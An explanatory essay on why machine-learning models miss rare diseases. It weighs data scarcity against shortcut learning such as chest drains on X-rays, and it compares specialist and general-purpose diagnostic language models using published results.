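A fine-tuned model may fail on the Lisfranc injury without using any shortcut. Injuries vary in severity and feet lie at different angles, and 37 images may not cover enough of that variety for the model to learn what the injury looks like. A shortage of examples is the simplest explanation for failures on rare diseases. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the dominant challenge in recognising long-tail classes in everyday photographs.

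Having few cases also makes it hard to tell a sign of disease from a coincidence. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant feature that is present in half of all images. The chance that all n images of a disease have it, or that none do, is 2¹⁻ⁿ. For ten images, that is one in 512, so if a network can detect 5,000 independent features of this kind, about ten will be in all ten images or in none by luck. For 30 images, the chance is one in 537 million.

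When a disease has only a few training images, they may all share an irrelevant feature by chance, and a model may treat that feature as a sign of the disease. If about half of other patients' images also have the feature, training on them usually corrects the error. It doesn't if the feature is uncommon in those images, as a clinic's printed label might be. Scarcity can therefore produce shortcuts even without mistakes in data collection.

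### When doubting a rare diagnosis is correct

A model that seldom diagnoses a rare disease may be right to do so. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 10,000, and a model has a sensitivity of 95% (the medical name for recall) and a false-positive rate of 1%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease:

P(disease | positive) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

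Out of a million patients, 100 have the disease. The model correctly flags 95 of them, but it also flags 9,999 people who don't have it, so 0.94% of its positive results are right. The false-positive rate would have to fall below about one in 10,500 for a positive result to be more likely right than wrong. A positive result on a second test with the same error rates would raise the probability that the patient has the disease to 47%, provided the two tests' mistakes were independent.

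If a model can give only one answer, a common diagnosis will therefore usually be the best choice. But the positive result has raised the patient's probability of disease 94-fold, which may justify a cheap further test. A model can give the doctor this information by reporting probabilities or a ranked list. Assigning every patient the same 0.01% probability would be correct on average but would not show which patients are at higher risk.

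Scarcity also affects testing. If a model detects the disease in all ten patients available for a test, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity still runs from 69% to 100%.

### How common diseases dominate training

Cross-entropy loss is averaged over all training cases, so a disease with few cases has little effect on the average. If ten of 10,000 training images show a rare disease, a model that gives every image a 0.1% probability of that disease has an average loss of 0.008, although the loss on each of the ten images is 6.9. With batches of 32, one pass through the data takes 313 batches, and at most ten of them include an image of the disease, while the rest update the network using only other images.

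Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, describe an extreme effect of this imbalance, which they call minority collapse. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for each class, and an image scores highly for a class if its features line up with that class's vector. When all classes are the same size, training spreads the vectors as far apart as possible. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, which limits the vectors' length. When classes are unequal, separating the common ones lowers the average loss most, so training pushes their vectors apart while the rare classes' vectors draw together. Beyond a certain ratio of common to rare examples, the rare classes' vectors become identical, and the network gives all the rare classes the same probability as one another for any image.

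The researchers predicted this from a simplified mathematical model, then observed it in networks trained on small photographs and pictures of clothing. They also held the rare classes at five or six examples each while adding examples to the common classes. At a ratio of 1,000 to one, accuracy on new images of the rare classes fell. The share of rare cases in a dataset therefore matters as well as their number. By the same logic, a hospital that added thousands of healthy X-rays to its training data could make its model worse at telling two rare lung diseases apart. The risk may be smaller in fine-tuning, because the pretrained encoder might already separate the two diseases. Developers often respond to imbalance by giving rare cases more weight in the loss.

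### Why a long tail may need memorising

A network that has undergone minority collapse cannot fit its rare training cases. Overfitting is the opposite fault, and the usual advice is to stop a model from memorising individual cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that with a long tail this advice can make a model less accurate on new cases. He measures how far a model has memorised the label of a training case i by comparing training with and without that case:

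memorisation of i = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

If a model labels an unusual X-ray correctly 90% of the time when trained on that X-ray and 20% of the time when not, the score is 0.7, which means the model has largely memorised the label.

Feldman treats each label as a mixture of subtypes, many of them rare. If a subtype appears once among 50,000 training cases, memorising that example will probably help with future patients if about one patient in 50,000 has the subtype, but it is almost useless if only one in a billion does. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorise both. Feldman's worked example has 50,000 subtypes, each with a frequency inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the first. About 17% of 50,000 sampled cases would then be the only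 one of their subtype. An algorithm that failed to fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

The argument depends on coupling, Feldman's term for how learning from one case carries over to others of the same subtype. A network that memorises an X-ray by the shape of a tumour may recognise the next patient's tumour, but one that memorises it by the lettering in the corner will not. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare features can also help with new combinations of features. But a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorising can lower performance when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to typical datasets. Wrong labels are a concern in large X-ray collections, many of which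 are labelled by software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports.

Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, which prevents the model from memorising single cases. Feldman cites a comparison on photographs of house numbers in which training with differential privacy reached 82.7% accuracy and ordinary training reached 92.8%. He argues that the method reduces accuracy most for infrequent groups, so a hospital that used it to protect patients might lose the most accuracy on its rarest diseases.

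### What a shortcut adds to scarcity

The arguments so far would apply to a dataset with no shortcuts. A hypothetical set of 10,000 X-rays, with the chest tube again as the shortcut, shows what changes when there is one.

| | With a drain | Without a drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Common pneumothorax | 891 | 99 | 990 |
| Rare form of pneumothorax | 0 | 10 | 10 |

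The rule "a drain means pneumothorax" is right for 9,801 of the X-rays (98.01%) but misses all ten patients with the rare form. A model that also learned to recognise the rare form would be only 0.1 percentage points more accurate, at 98.11%. A developer who compared the two models on a few thousand new X-rays might not notice the difference.

How much harm the drain does depends on what the rare form looks like. If the rare form shares a visible sign with the common form, such as the edge of the collapsed lung, then without the drain the model could learn this sign from all 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax. Once the model relies on the drain, though, it learns little more from the 891 treated patients, whose X-rays could otherwise have helped it recognise the rare form. The same thing happened in the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays. In the simple model that adds up weighted features, the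 combined correction towards using the sign is 79% smaller than it was before the model learned the rule.

If the rare form has a sign that no common case shares, the drain makes almost no difference. With or without that shortcut, the model has ten examples to learn the sign from, and the whole problem is that there are too few of them.

A large network can also memorise the ten images, using details such as an unusual rib or a mark on the film, which lowers its training error from 1.99% to 1.89%. The next patient with the rare form will have different ribs and no such mark, so the model will still miss the disease. Feldman's argument for memorising does not apply here, because nothing the model has stored helps it diagnose other patients.

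### Hidden subclasses in real images

In the example, the label "pneumothorax" covers both forms, so the rare one is a hidden subclass. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) looks for such subclasses in three sets of X-rays. It proposes four reasons a model might do badly on a subclass: few cases, poor labels, signs that are hard to see, and a misleading cue.

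Their hip-fracture results give the scarcity view some support. The model found 98.1% of all fractures but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone and made up 13% of the total. However, the rarest type was not the hardest to detect. The model found 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures, which lie lower on the bone and made up only 5%. Results from a collection of bone and joint X-rays are stronger evidence against the scarcity view. Among three kinds of abnormality, joint wear was the most common and had an AUROC of 0.76, while metal implants were the least common and had an AUROC of 0.98. Implants are easy to see, but joint wear is often subtle, and the dataset's labels marked as abnormal only 60% of the X-rays that showed it.

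The third dataset was the NIH chest X-ray collection, where a radiologist found a drain in about 80% of the test images with a pneumothorax. The model's AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. But reliance on the drain is not the only possible explanation for the gap. If the training images were like the test images, the model also had fewer untreated cases to learn from. The collapsed lung may also have been harder to see in those cases.

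In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) partly tested whether more data would help. They trained models on between 4,000 and 24,000 CheXpert images, half of which showed a pneumothorax, and tested the models on images with and without drains.

| AUROC for pneumothorax | 4,000 training images | 24,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, with drains | 0.802 | 0.847 |
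| CheXpert, without drains | 0.698 | 0.767 |
| NIH, with drains | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| NIH, without drains | 0.582 | 0.655 |

Six times as much training data improved every score, as expected under the scarcity view. But the gap between patients with and without drains barely narrowed, and the model trained on the most data scored lower on patients without drains than the model trained on the least data scored on patients with them. The larger training sets came from the same source, so the extra images presumably had the same link between drains and diagnosis. Collecting more cases in the same way therefore corrects a shortcut only slowly.

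*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can fail on untreated patients even after learning from enough examples. They fine-tuned a network on 2,307 CheXpert images in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax and 25% of patients without one had a chest drain. The AUROC was 0.995 on test images where the drain and the diagnosis agreed. It was 0.23 where they conflicted, so the model usually ranked a patient with only a drain above a patient with only a pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen then adjusted the scores separately for images with and without a drain, so that both groups had the same assumed rate of pneumothorax. This brought the AUROC to 0.73 in both tests without changing the network.

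The network must therefore have learned some real signs of pneumothorax, but the drain had outweighed them. The test sets totaled only 100 images, and pneumothorax had far more training examples than a rare disease would. A network trained on ten cases of a disease might not have learned any real signs for such an adjustment to recover.

Subclasses can be hard to find because nobody has recorded them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical models fail do not always match the information developers have about patients. For example, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that models reading mammograms were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of the breast tissue. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age,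 so checking accuracy by race and age alone would not have explained the errors.

### Why models learn easy cues first

Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest features that reduce the training error, which researchers call simplicity bias. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this by training networks to tell coats from dresses. Above each picture of clothing they placed a second picture, a cue that matched the label perfectly during training. When the cue was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to recognise than clothing, accuracy was 51% with the cue blanked out. When it was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to recognise than clothing, accuracy without the cue was 99%. The cue predicted the label equally well in both cases, so the difference came from how easy it was to learn.

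Murali and colleagues measure ease by prediction depth. At each layer of the network, they predict an image's label from the training images with the most similar outputs, and they record the earliest layer after which the label stops changing. On NIH X-rays, the average depth was 53 when every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75 when none did. Peaks in prediction depth at the early layers, which the researchers attribute to drains and other irrelevant marks, were already visible after one pass through the training data. The final model had an AUROC of 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for those without, close to the earlier result on the same collection.

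A rare disease with a subtle sign is harder for a network to learn, because the sign takes longer to learn and the network sees few examples of it. Stopping training when the validation score is highest doesn't prevent the network from relying on a spurious cue if the validation images contain the same cue as the training images. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a simplified class of models, that relying on such a cue can improve performance on data from the same source as the training data.

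### Why a larger model may not help

A larger network can learn more complicated features but may still be worse at recognising a rare disease, because greater size can increase errors on rare groups. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. They weighted the training cases so that each combination of sex and hair colour counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new images in its worst group. The largest networks classified every training image correctly but misclassified more than 60% of new images of blond men, their worst group, even though their average error was lower than the small network's. Without the weighting, the worst-group error was high at every size.

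Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A small network can't memorise all the blond men, so with the weighting it can reduce the loss only by learning what blond hair looks like. A large network can use sex as a shortcut for most people and memorise the few exceptions. This takes less memorising than relying on the genuine feature, which is noisier. In the drain example, the exceptions would include the ten patients with the rare form.

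To test this explanation, researchers simulated 3,000 cases in which one set of features reflected the true label and another reflected a cue that matched the label 90% of the time. Large models again did worse than small ones on the exceptions. When the researchers replaced the cue with noise but kept the group sizes the same, the largest models did best. Extra model size did more harm to the worst-performing group when the cue was clearer in the data. The harm therefore required a strong cue as well as a small number of exceptions.

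A more recent result complicates the claim that larger models are worse. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small networks built like language models to predict whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The networks could use whether the largest number was odd or even as a shortcut. When this cue matched the answer in half the examples, and so gave no information, none of 30 two-layer networks learned the real rule. When it matched in 90%, 23 of the 30 did. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network gets the easy 90% right, those examples stop affecting it and the exceptions drive the rest of its training. Among the simplest networks, which had one layer, the number that learned the rule fell from ten in 30 to none when the cue was stronger.

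The networks had about 1,600 exceptions to learn from, and all of them followed an exact rule. Ten X-rays of a disease that varies from patient to patient give a model much less to learn from, so the result is only weak evidence that a larger diagnostic model would avoid the shortcut.

### An experiment to separate the two causes

Researchers could separate the effects of scarcity and shortcuts by holding the number of rare cases fixed and varying only the shortcut. In the drain example, they would keep the ten rare cases, the 990 common ones and the 9,000 X-rays without a pneumothorax, but reduce the number of common cases with a drain from 891 to ten. Drains would then appear in about 1% of common cases, the same as in patients without a pneumothorax, and would no longer help to predict the diagnosis. The researchers would train the same network on each version and test both models on new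 patients with the rare form. If both models missed these patients, scarcity would be enough to explain the failure. If only the model trained on the original version missed them, the shortcut would be the cause. Repeating the comparison with 30, 100 and 300 rare cases would show how many extra rare cases are needed to offset the shortcut.

Treated and untreated patients may differ in how severe the collapse is, so the comparison would require matching the images for severity or adding and removing drains digitally. The test would also need many more patients than the ten used for training. One solution is to take a disease with hundreds of cases and withhold most of them from training, though the disease would then be rare only in the dataset. For pneumothorax, drain annotations already exist for 3,709 NIH images. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*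 (2026) uses them to study the drain shortcut in a model pretrained on images and text.

No published medical study appears to have run this experiment on a rare disease. Jabbour and colleagues came closest. They kept the training set size and the frequency of heart failure similar and changed only the link between the disease and a patient attribute. When sex matched heart failure exactly in the training data, the AUROC on unskewed test patients was 0.66, compared with 0.81 when there was no link. Zech's team also kept the number of cases fixed across five pneumonia datasets while changing the link between pneumonia and the hospital. A shortage of examples can't explain either result, but heart failure and pneumonia are common, and neither team tested with very few cases. Knopp's team had only 24 patients with peripheral artery disease in their most skewed training set, which is closer to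 the scale of a rare disease, but that condition is also common.

Other researchers have built datasets that would suit the experiment. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses sets of skin images in which the link between irrelevant marks and cancer ranges from random to highly biased. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares ways of reducing shortcuts on three datasets, one of them of handwritten digits. It keeps the training link between shortcut and label in one test set, removes it in another and reverses it in a third. In *SpurBreast* (2025), a breast MRI dataset, models trained on data that linked tumours to the scanner's magnetic field strength reached about 100% accuracy in validation but 50% in testing. Links with ethnicity or menopause did much less harm. The skin and breast studies concern cancer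 or tumour detection, and all three studies vary the cue rather than the number of rare cases.

Using microscope images of tissue, Hackstein and Bender held the number of positive images at 100 and kept the strength of the link between diagnosis and hospital fixed, while varying the number of negative images. Average accuracy across the groups was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives, improved as they added negatives, and fell again at 30 negatives for each positive. Extra negatives can therefore weaken a shortcut up to a point, after which the imbalance itself lowers accuracy.

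In a separate test, the researchers removed the hospital link and used ten negatives for each positive. Doubling the positives from 100 to 200 raised F1 from 86.9% to 92.0%, so scarcity lowered performance even without that shortcut. They also reached 92.0% with only 100 positives by generating altered images that changed the model's prediction, then retraining the model on those images with the correct labels. This suggests that scarcity lowered performance partly because the model relied on coincidental cues. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the correct labels came from another model trained on better data.

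Outside medicine, Wan and colleagues compared a network trained on equal numbers of images per class with one trained on a long-tailed version of the same dataset. They mapped which parts of each image contributed most to the prediction. The maps were similar for common classes but differed substantially for rare ones, and in one example the network trained on long-tailed data recognised a speedboat largely by the sea around it. They argue that when a class has only a few images, those images often share a background, which the network can then treat as a reliable sign of the class. However, the maps might also differ simply because the network had learned the rare classes badly. Wan and colleagues describe the role of shortcuts in long-tailed data as largely unexplored.

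Data on actual rare diseases may not yet be good enough for the experiment. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* describes a model for rare neurological diseases that made no errors on its internal test set, which appears to contradict the scarcity view. However, the dataset had no patient identifiers, so the researchers could not rule out that images of the same person appeared in both training and testing. They also warn of hidden confounding, so the model may have recognised the patients or the source of their scans instead of learning the diseases from a small collection.

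## How specialist and general-purpose models perform on rare diseases

If a model fails on rare diseases because it has had too few examples, its developers can try to supply the missing knowledge through broad pretraining or through further training on those diseases. A large general-purpose model learns from much of the published medical literature, and some researchers argue that this makes narrow medical fine-tuning unnecessary. Others argue that rare diseases make up so little of that literature that a model needs further training aimed at them.

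Both specialist and general-purpose models have achieved high scores, but many of the comparisons behind those scores change several things at once. A specialist model may differ in size from the general-purpose model, receive more complete patient records or have access to a database of diseases. A comparison isolates the effect of fine-tuning only if researchers test the same model before and after fine-tuning, on the same cases and with the same information.

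### What general-purpose models can do

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

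However, hard cases don't always involve rare diseases. Common diseases are hard to diagnose when they appear in an unusual way, and some rare diseases are easy to confirm once a doctor thinks of them. The study also can't show whether medical fine-tuning would have helped, because it compared an AI system with doctors.

In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on 8,567 rare disease cases from a collection of published case reports and hospital records that covers more than 7,000 conditions. GPT-5 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.1% of cases when given only the information from a first visit, and in 81.0% when also given laboratory and imaging results. Some of the published cases may have been in GPT-5's pretraining data, which would inflate both figures.

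RareLens collects possible diagnoses from several language models and uses a trained procedure to combine them into one ranked list. It scored 65.5% at the first visit and 88.4% after the tests. Together, the models suggested an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per first visit. In cases where at least ten models had ranked a wrong diagnosis first, RareLens ranked the correct one first 15.3% of the time, presumably because the correct diagnosis appeared lower on some of their lists. When a model misses a rare disease, the cause may therefore sometimes be poor ranking rather than missing knowledge.

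A study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2026 avoids the problem of memorised answers by using patients whom doctors had been unable to diagnose. Researchers from OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital used an OpenAI reasoning model to reanalyse 376 cases. The model received coded symptoms, selected clinical notes and a filtered table of genetic variants. Its leads resulted in 18 diagnoses, or about 5%, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). LabMedica's *AI reasoning model generates diagnostic leads for unresolved rare disease cases* reports that a result counted as a diagnosis only after clinicians had reviewed the evidence, a certified laboratory had confirmed the variant and the care team had told the family.

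The team had first tried the model on 20 solved cases. It seemed to get 19 right, but the researchers found that in the remaining case the model had flagged a second diagnosis that clinicians had missed, according to an article from the medical publisher JMIR.

This is good evidence that the 18 diagnoses are correct, but weaker evidence of how much the model contributed. Catherine Brownstein, one of the lead researchers, notes in ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) that a negative genetic test may not stay negative, because researchers keep discovering new genes. The count of 18 doesn't show how many a specialist or another program would have found by rechecking the same files.

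### A medically adapted model against a general one

*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is often a better guide to ordinary hospital patients than published cases are, and its results were much worse. The team searched the notes of 1,000 patients in MIMIC-IV, a large American collection of hospital records. Software found possible mentions of rare diseases in 223 patients, and four medical students checked them. The team kept the 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed.

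Software extracted each patient's signs and symptoms from the notes and converted them to terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard medical vocabulary. The models received these terms, an average of 128 per patient, instead of the notes, and had to name the ten most likely rare diseases.

| Model | Medically fine-tuned | Correct disease ranked first | Correct disease in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
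| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 19.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | No | 18.6% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | No | 13.8% | 31.0% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Yes | 11.0% | 25.5% |
| Mixtral 70B | No | 7.6% | 20.7% |

Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model, ranked the correct disease first for 28 patients, while OpenBioLLM, which was fine-tuned for biomedicine, did so for 16. Eiz AlDin and colleagues fairly conclude that biomedical fine-tuning does not necessarily help with rare diseases, but the comparison can't show that fine-tuning did harm. OpenBioLLM's developers started from Llama 3, an earlier release, so Llama 3.3 may have done better simply because it was newer. OpenBioLLM was also trained on biomedicine in general, which is different from training on rare diseases.

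The task may also be unusually hard, because a rare disease mentioned in a hospital note may have little to do with why the patient was admitted. Most of the 128 terms would then describe something else. The models did better when a patient's symptoms overlapped more with the disease's documented profile.

### Fine-tuning on published cases of skin disease

The clearest test of targeted training comes from dermatology. *Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DermCase, a dataset of 6,354 cases drawn from case reports in 45 dermatology journals. Each case includes images, a question about the patient and a worked chain of reasoning. The language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the questions and reasoning from the published reports. A dermatologist reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 90% of the reasoning chains clinically sound.

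Among 22 untuned vision-language models tested on DermCase, MedGemma-27B did best, naming the right diagnosis in 26.1% of cases. Liu and colleagues contrast the smaller MedGemma-4B's 13.0% with its 71.8% on an earlier test of common skin conditions. That test had only 79 possible diagnoses, while DermCase has 2,101 and gives no list to choose from, so rarity isn't the only difference between the two.

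Medically trained models did not consistently outperform general-purpose ones. General-purpose models about the size of MedGemma-4B scored between 10% and 16%, some above it and some below. MedGemma-27B scored much higher than these models, but its lead could be due to size, since the largest general-purpose model in the comparison had about nine billion parameters.

The team then fine-tuned three of the models on 5,583 cases to write their reasoning as well as the diagnosis, and held out 771 cases for testing. (The main text gives 5,154 training cases, but 5,583 plus the 771 test cases equals the full dataset.) They reported the improvements as relative gains. The last column below shows the fine-tuned scores estimated by applying those gains to the untuned scores, assuming that both were measured on the same test cases.

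| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Relative gain | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-4B | 15.3% | 95.6% | 29.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 13.0% | 151.6% | 32.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | 26.1% | 52.8% | 39.9% |

These large gains support the case for targeted training. After fine-tuning, MedGemma-4B did better than an untuned version almost seven times its size. But the best model was still wrong about 60% of the time.

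Further training by direct preference optimisation (DPO) added less than 0.6%. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same question. The worse answers contained reasoning that an AI model had written with deliberate errors. The fine-tuned models may rarely have made these errors, which would leave them little to learn.

It is less clear what the models learned from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers froze the image encoders, so the models could only learn to make better use of the text and of the visual features they could already extract from the photographs. The text included test results, and in one published example the biopsy report names the correct diagnosis. If many questions were like this, the models could have improved by learning to find the diagnosis in the text.

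DermCase also mixes rare diseases with unusual cases of common ones. Its most frequent diagnoses are two common skin cancers, basal cell carcinoma (86 cases) and squamous cell carcinoma (83), followed by psoriasis (78). Another 1,277 conditions have one case each. If the cases were split randomly, about a fifth of the test cases involved a condition that was absent from the training set. The published accuracy combines these cases with the rest, so it does not show whether fine-tuning helps with unseen diseases.

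The training and test cases also come from the same kind of journal article, rewritten by the same AI model, so this is an in-distribution test. Some of the gain could come from learning how case reports present a diagnosis. The fine-tuned MedGemma models also produced lists of possible diagnoses that were more precise but left out more of the conditions considered in the original reports. A doctor who wants a reminder of rare possibilities might prefer a longer list.

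### Training on hospital records

RareSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, is a much larger attempt at targeted training. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They fine-tuned it on 149,341 texts about rare diseases, including 48,852 hospital records, 30,101 published case reports and 34,666 synthetic cases. They then fine-tuned it on 17,477 chains of diagnostic reasoning, most of which DeepSeek-R1 had written.

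RareSeek-R1 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 68.4% of 4,306 held-out records from the hospitals that supplied the training data, compared with 48.7% for OpenAI's o1. It scored 71.9% on 283 records from other hospitals, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5. None of the training records came from those other hospitals, but some came from the regional data platform they belong to, so their records may have been unusually similar to the training data. The lead was only 39.2% to 35.3% on RareBench, a public set of 1,197 cases described only by coded symptoms.

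These competing models differ from RareSeek-R1 in more than fine-tuning, so Yang and colleagues also trained several publicly available models in the same two stages and tested them after each stage.

| Average gain in accuracy | Same hospitals | Other hospitals | RareBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on rare-disease texts | 11.8% | 9.6% | 4.4% |
| Further gain after training on reasoning | 9.5% | 7.9% | 3.9% |

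Both stages helped in every test, which is good evidence that fine-tuning itself can improve the diagnosis of rare diseases. The gains on RareBench were less than half those at the original hospitals. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from familiarity with a particular kind of record, although coded symptoms also give a model less information.

RareSeek-R1's high scores also come from tests that include few diseases. The 4,306 records cover only 75 diseases, and the 283 records cover 21. Another test used 147 patients from one of the original hospitals, who had 109 different diseases. The model's accuracy was 31.2% when it had only their written records. These patients had all had genetic sequencing, so they may have been harder to diagnose for reasons other than the range of diseases. Still, 31.2% is probably a better guide than 68.4% to how the model performs across a wide range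 of rare diseases. None of these tests shows how it performs on diseases absent from its training, because the medical texts in its training data alone describe 6,820 rare diseases.

RareSeek-R1 could also be relying partly on shortcuts. It was right 47.5% of the time when given only the chief complaint (the brief statement of why a patient has come to hospital), which is surprisingly high for rare diseases. Some complaints may have mentioned an earlier diagnosis, or the model may have learned which diseases these hospitals see most often.

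Yang and colleagues also found that the model's reasoning drew on treatments, such as sildenafil, which doctors often prescribe for pulmonary arterial hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). The drug is a useful clue in an old record, but a patient who takes it for this condition already has at least a provisional diagnosis. Like the chest tube in an X-ray, the clue will be missing for the patients who most need the model's help.

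### Diseases with no real training cases

RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter language model, provides better evidence about diseases that are missing from the training data. Chen, Zhou and colleagues, a different team from the one behind RareLens, trained it on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 synthetic cases (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 2026).

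The synthetic cases came from lists of the symptoms that accompany each disease. For each case, the researchers chose up to three common symptoms, then added others at random, weighted by how often patients have them. They replaced some with vaguer terms, swapped in a few symptoms from similar diseases and sometimes left some out. GPT-4o then wrote a case history from the list without the name of the disease, so that it would not just describe a textbook patient. In a second round, the researchers gave it the diagnosis and it corrected anything implausible.

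DeepSeek-R1 wrote a reasoning trace for each case. If it reached the wrong diagnosis, the researchers told it the right one and asked it to try again. They trained RaDaR on the successful traces with supervised fine-tuning, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer its own correct attempts over its incorrect ones.

The main score was the share of cases in which the correct disease was among the model's first five suggestions. On case histories that ended before any diagnostic tests, RaDaR scored 42.5%, compared with 38.4% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1. RaDaR's lead over the next-best model was about one percentage point for diseases that affect one to five people in 10,000, but 6.9 points for those that affect about one in a million. On the 211 of 334 external cases that came from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, RaDaR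 scored 66.9% and the other two models about 62%. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so model size can't explain why RaDaR did better.

To test the synthetic cases, Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without them. Adding them raised accuracy by 7.3 points for diseases with no real training cases, and by less for diseases that had some. A model trained only on synthetic cases scored 39.1%, about the same as one trained only on real reports (37.6%). This suggests that a description of a disease can partly make up for a lack of real cases.

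The benefit grew slowly with the number of synthetic cases per disease, n:

accuracy ∝ n^0.082

Going from one case per disease to 30 therefore multiplied accuracy by 30^0.082, or about 1.3. On the hospital records, the exponent was 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.100), so the same increase in cases could have improved accuracy by a relative 5% to 41%.

The researchers could not create synthetic cases for some diseases because they had no list of symptoms for them. The model trained only on synthetic cases did worse on these diseases than on the others, but still significantly better than before fine-tuning. Since it cannot have learned about them from the fine-tuning data, it may have become better at working through a case history, or at recalling what it had learned about these diseases in pretraining. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from RaDaR's full training set because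 they also lacked a list of symptoms.

### Full records, coded symptoms and outside tools

The poor results in *MIMIC-RD* are easier to reconcile with these high scores when models are compared on similar information. Yang and colleagues also gave RareSeek-R1 only the coded symptoms from the 4,306 hospital records, and its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 19.2%, almost the same as Llama 3.3's 19.3% in *MIMIC-RD*. The match is partly a coincidence because the patients were different, but the fall shows how much a list of symptoms leaves out, such as the order of events and scan results.

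The form of the input also affects the comparison between RaDaR and DeepRare, an agentic system that Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. Its language models carry out a series of steps and can use outside tools, for example to search for similar cases. According to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), DeepRare accepts free text, coded symptoms or genetic data and ranks the most likely of 3,134 diseases. Ten specialists reviewed a sample of 180 cases and scored the accuracy of its references at 95.4%, which is not a measure of its diagnostic accuracy.

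Chen and colleagues ran DeepRare on patients from three hospitals, using coded symptoms. The table shows how often each system included the correct disease in its first five suggestions. DeepRare's scores are calculated from the published differences between its scores and RaDaR's.

| Hospital | RaDaR, full record | RaDaR, coded symptoms | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union (211 patients) | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
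| Xuanwu (35 patients) | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing (27 patients) | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

RaDaR did far better than DeepRare when it had the full record and DeepRare had only coded symptoms. When both had only coded symptoms, DeepRare did slightly better at two of the three hospitals, by three patients at one and two at the other. Most of RaDaR's lead therefore seems to come from using the full record. The comparison also used an incomplete version of DeepRare, because one of its search tools was unavailable and only some of its case library was public.

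Retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant information and gives it to the model, can matter more than either kind of training. Yang and colleagues connected RareSeek-R1 to a database that links genetic variants, genes, symptoms and diseases, and tested it on the 147 patients with sequencing data. The database raised accuracy only from 31.2% to 33.2% when the model had just the written record, but from 57.5% to 77.0% when it also had the patient's most suspicious variants.

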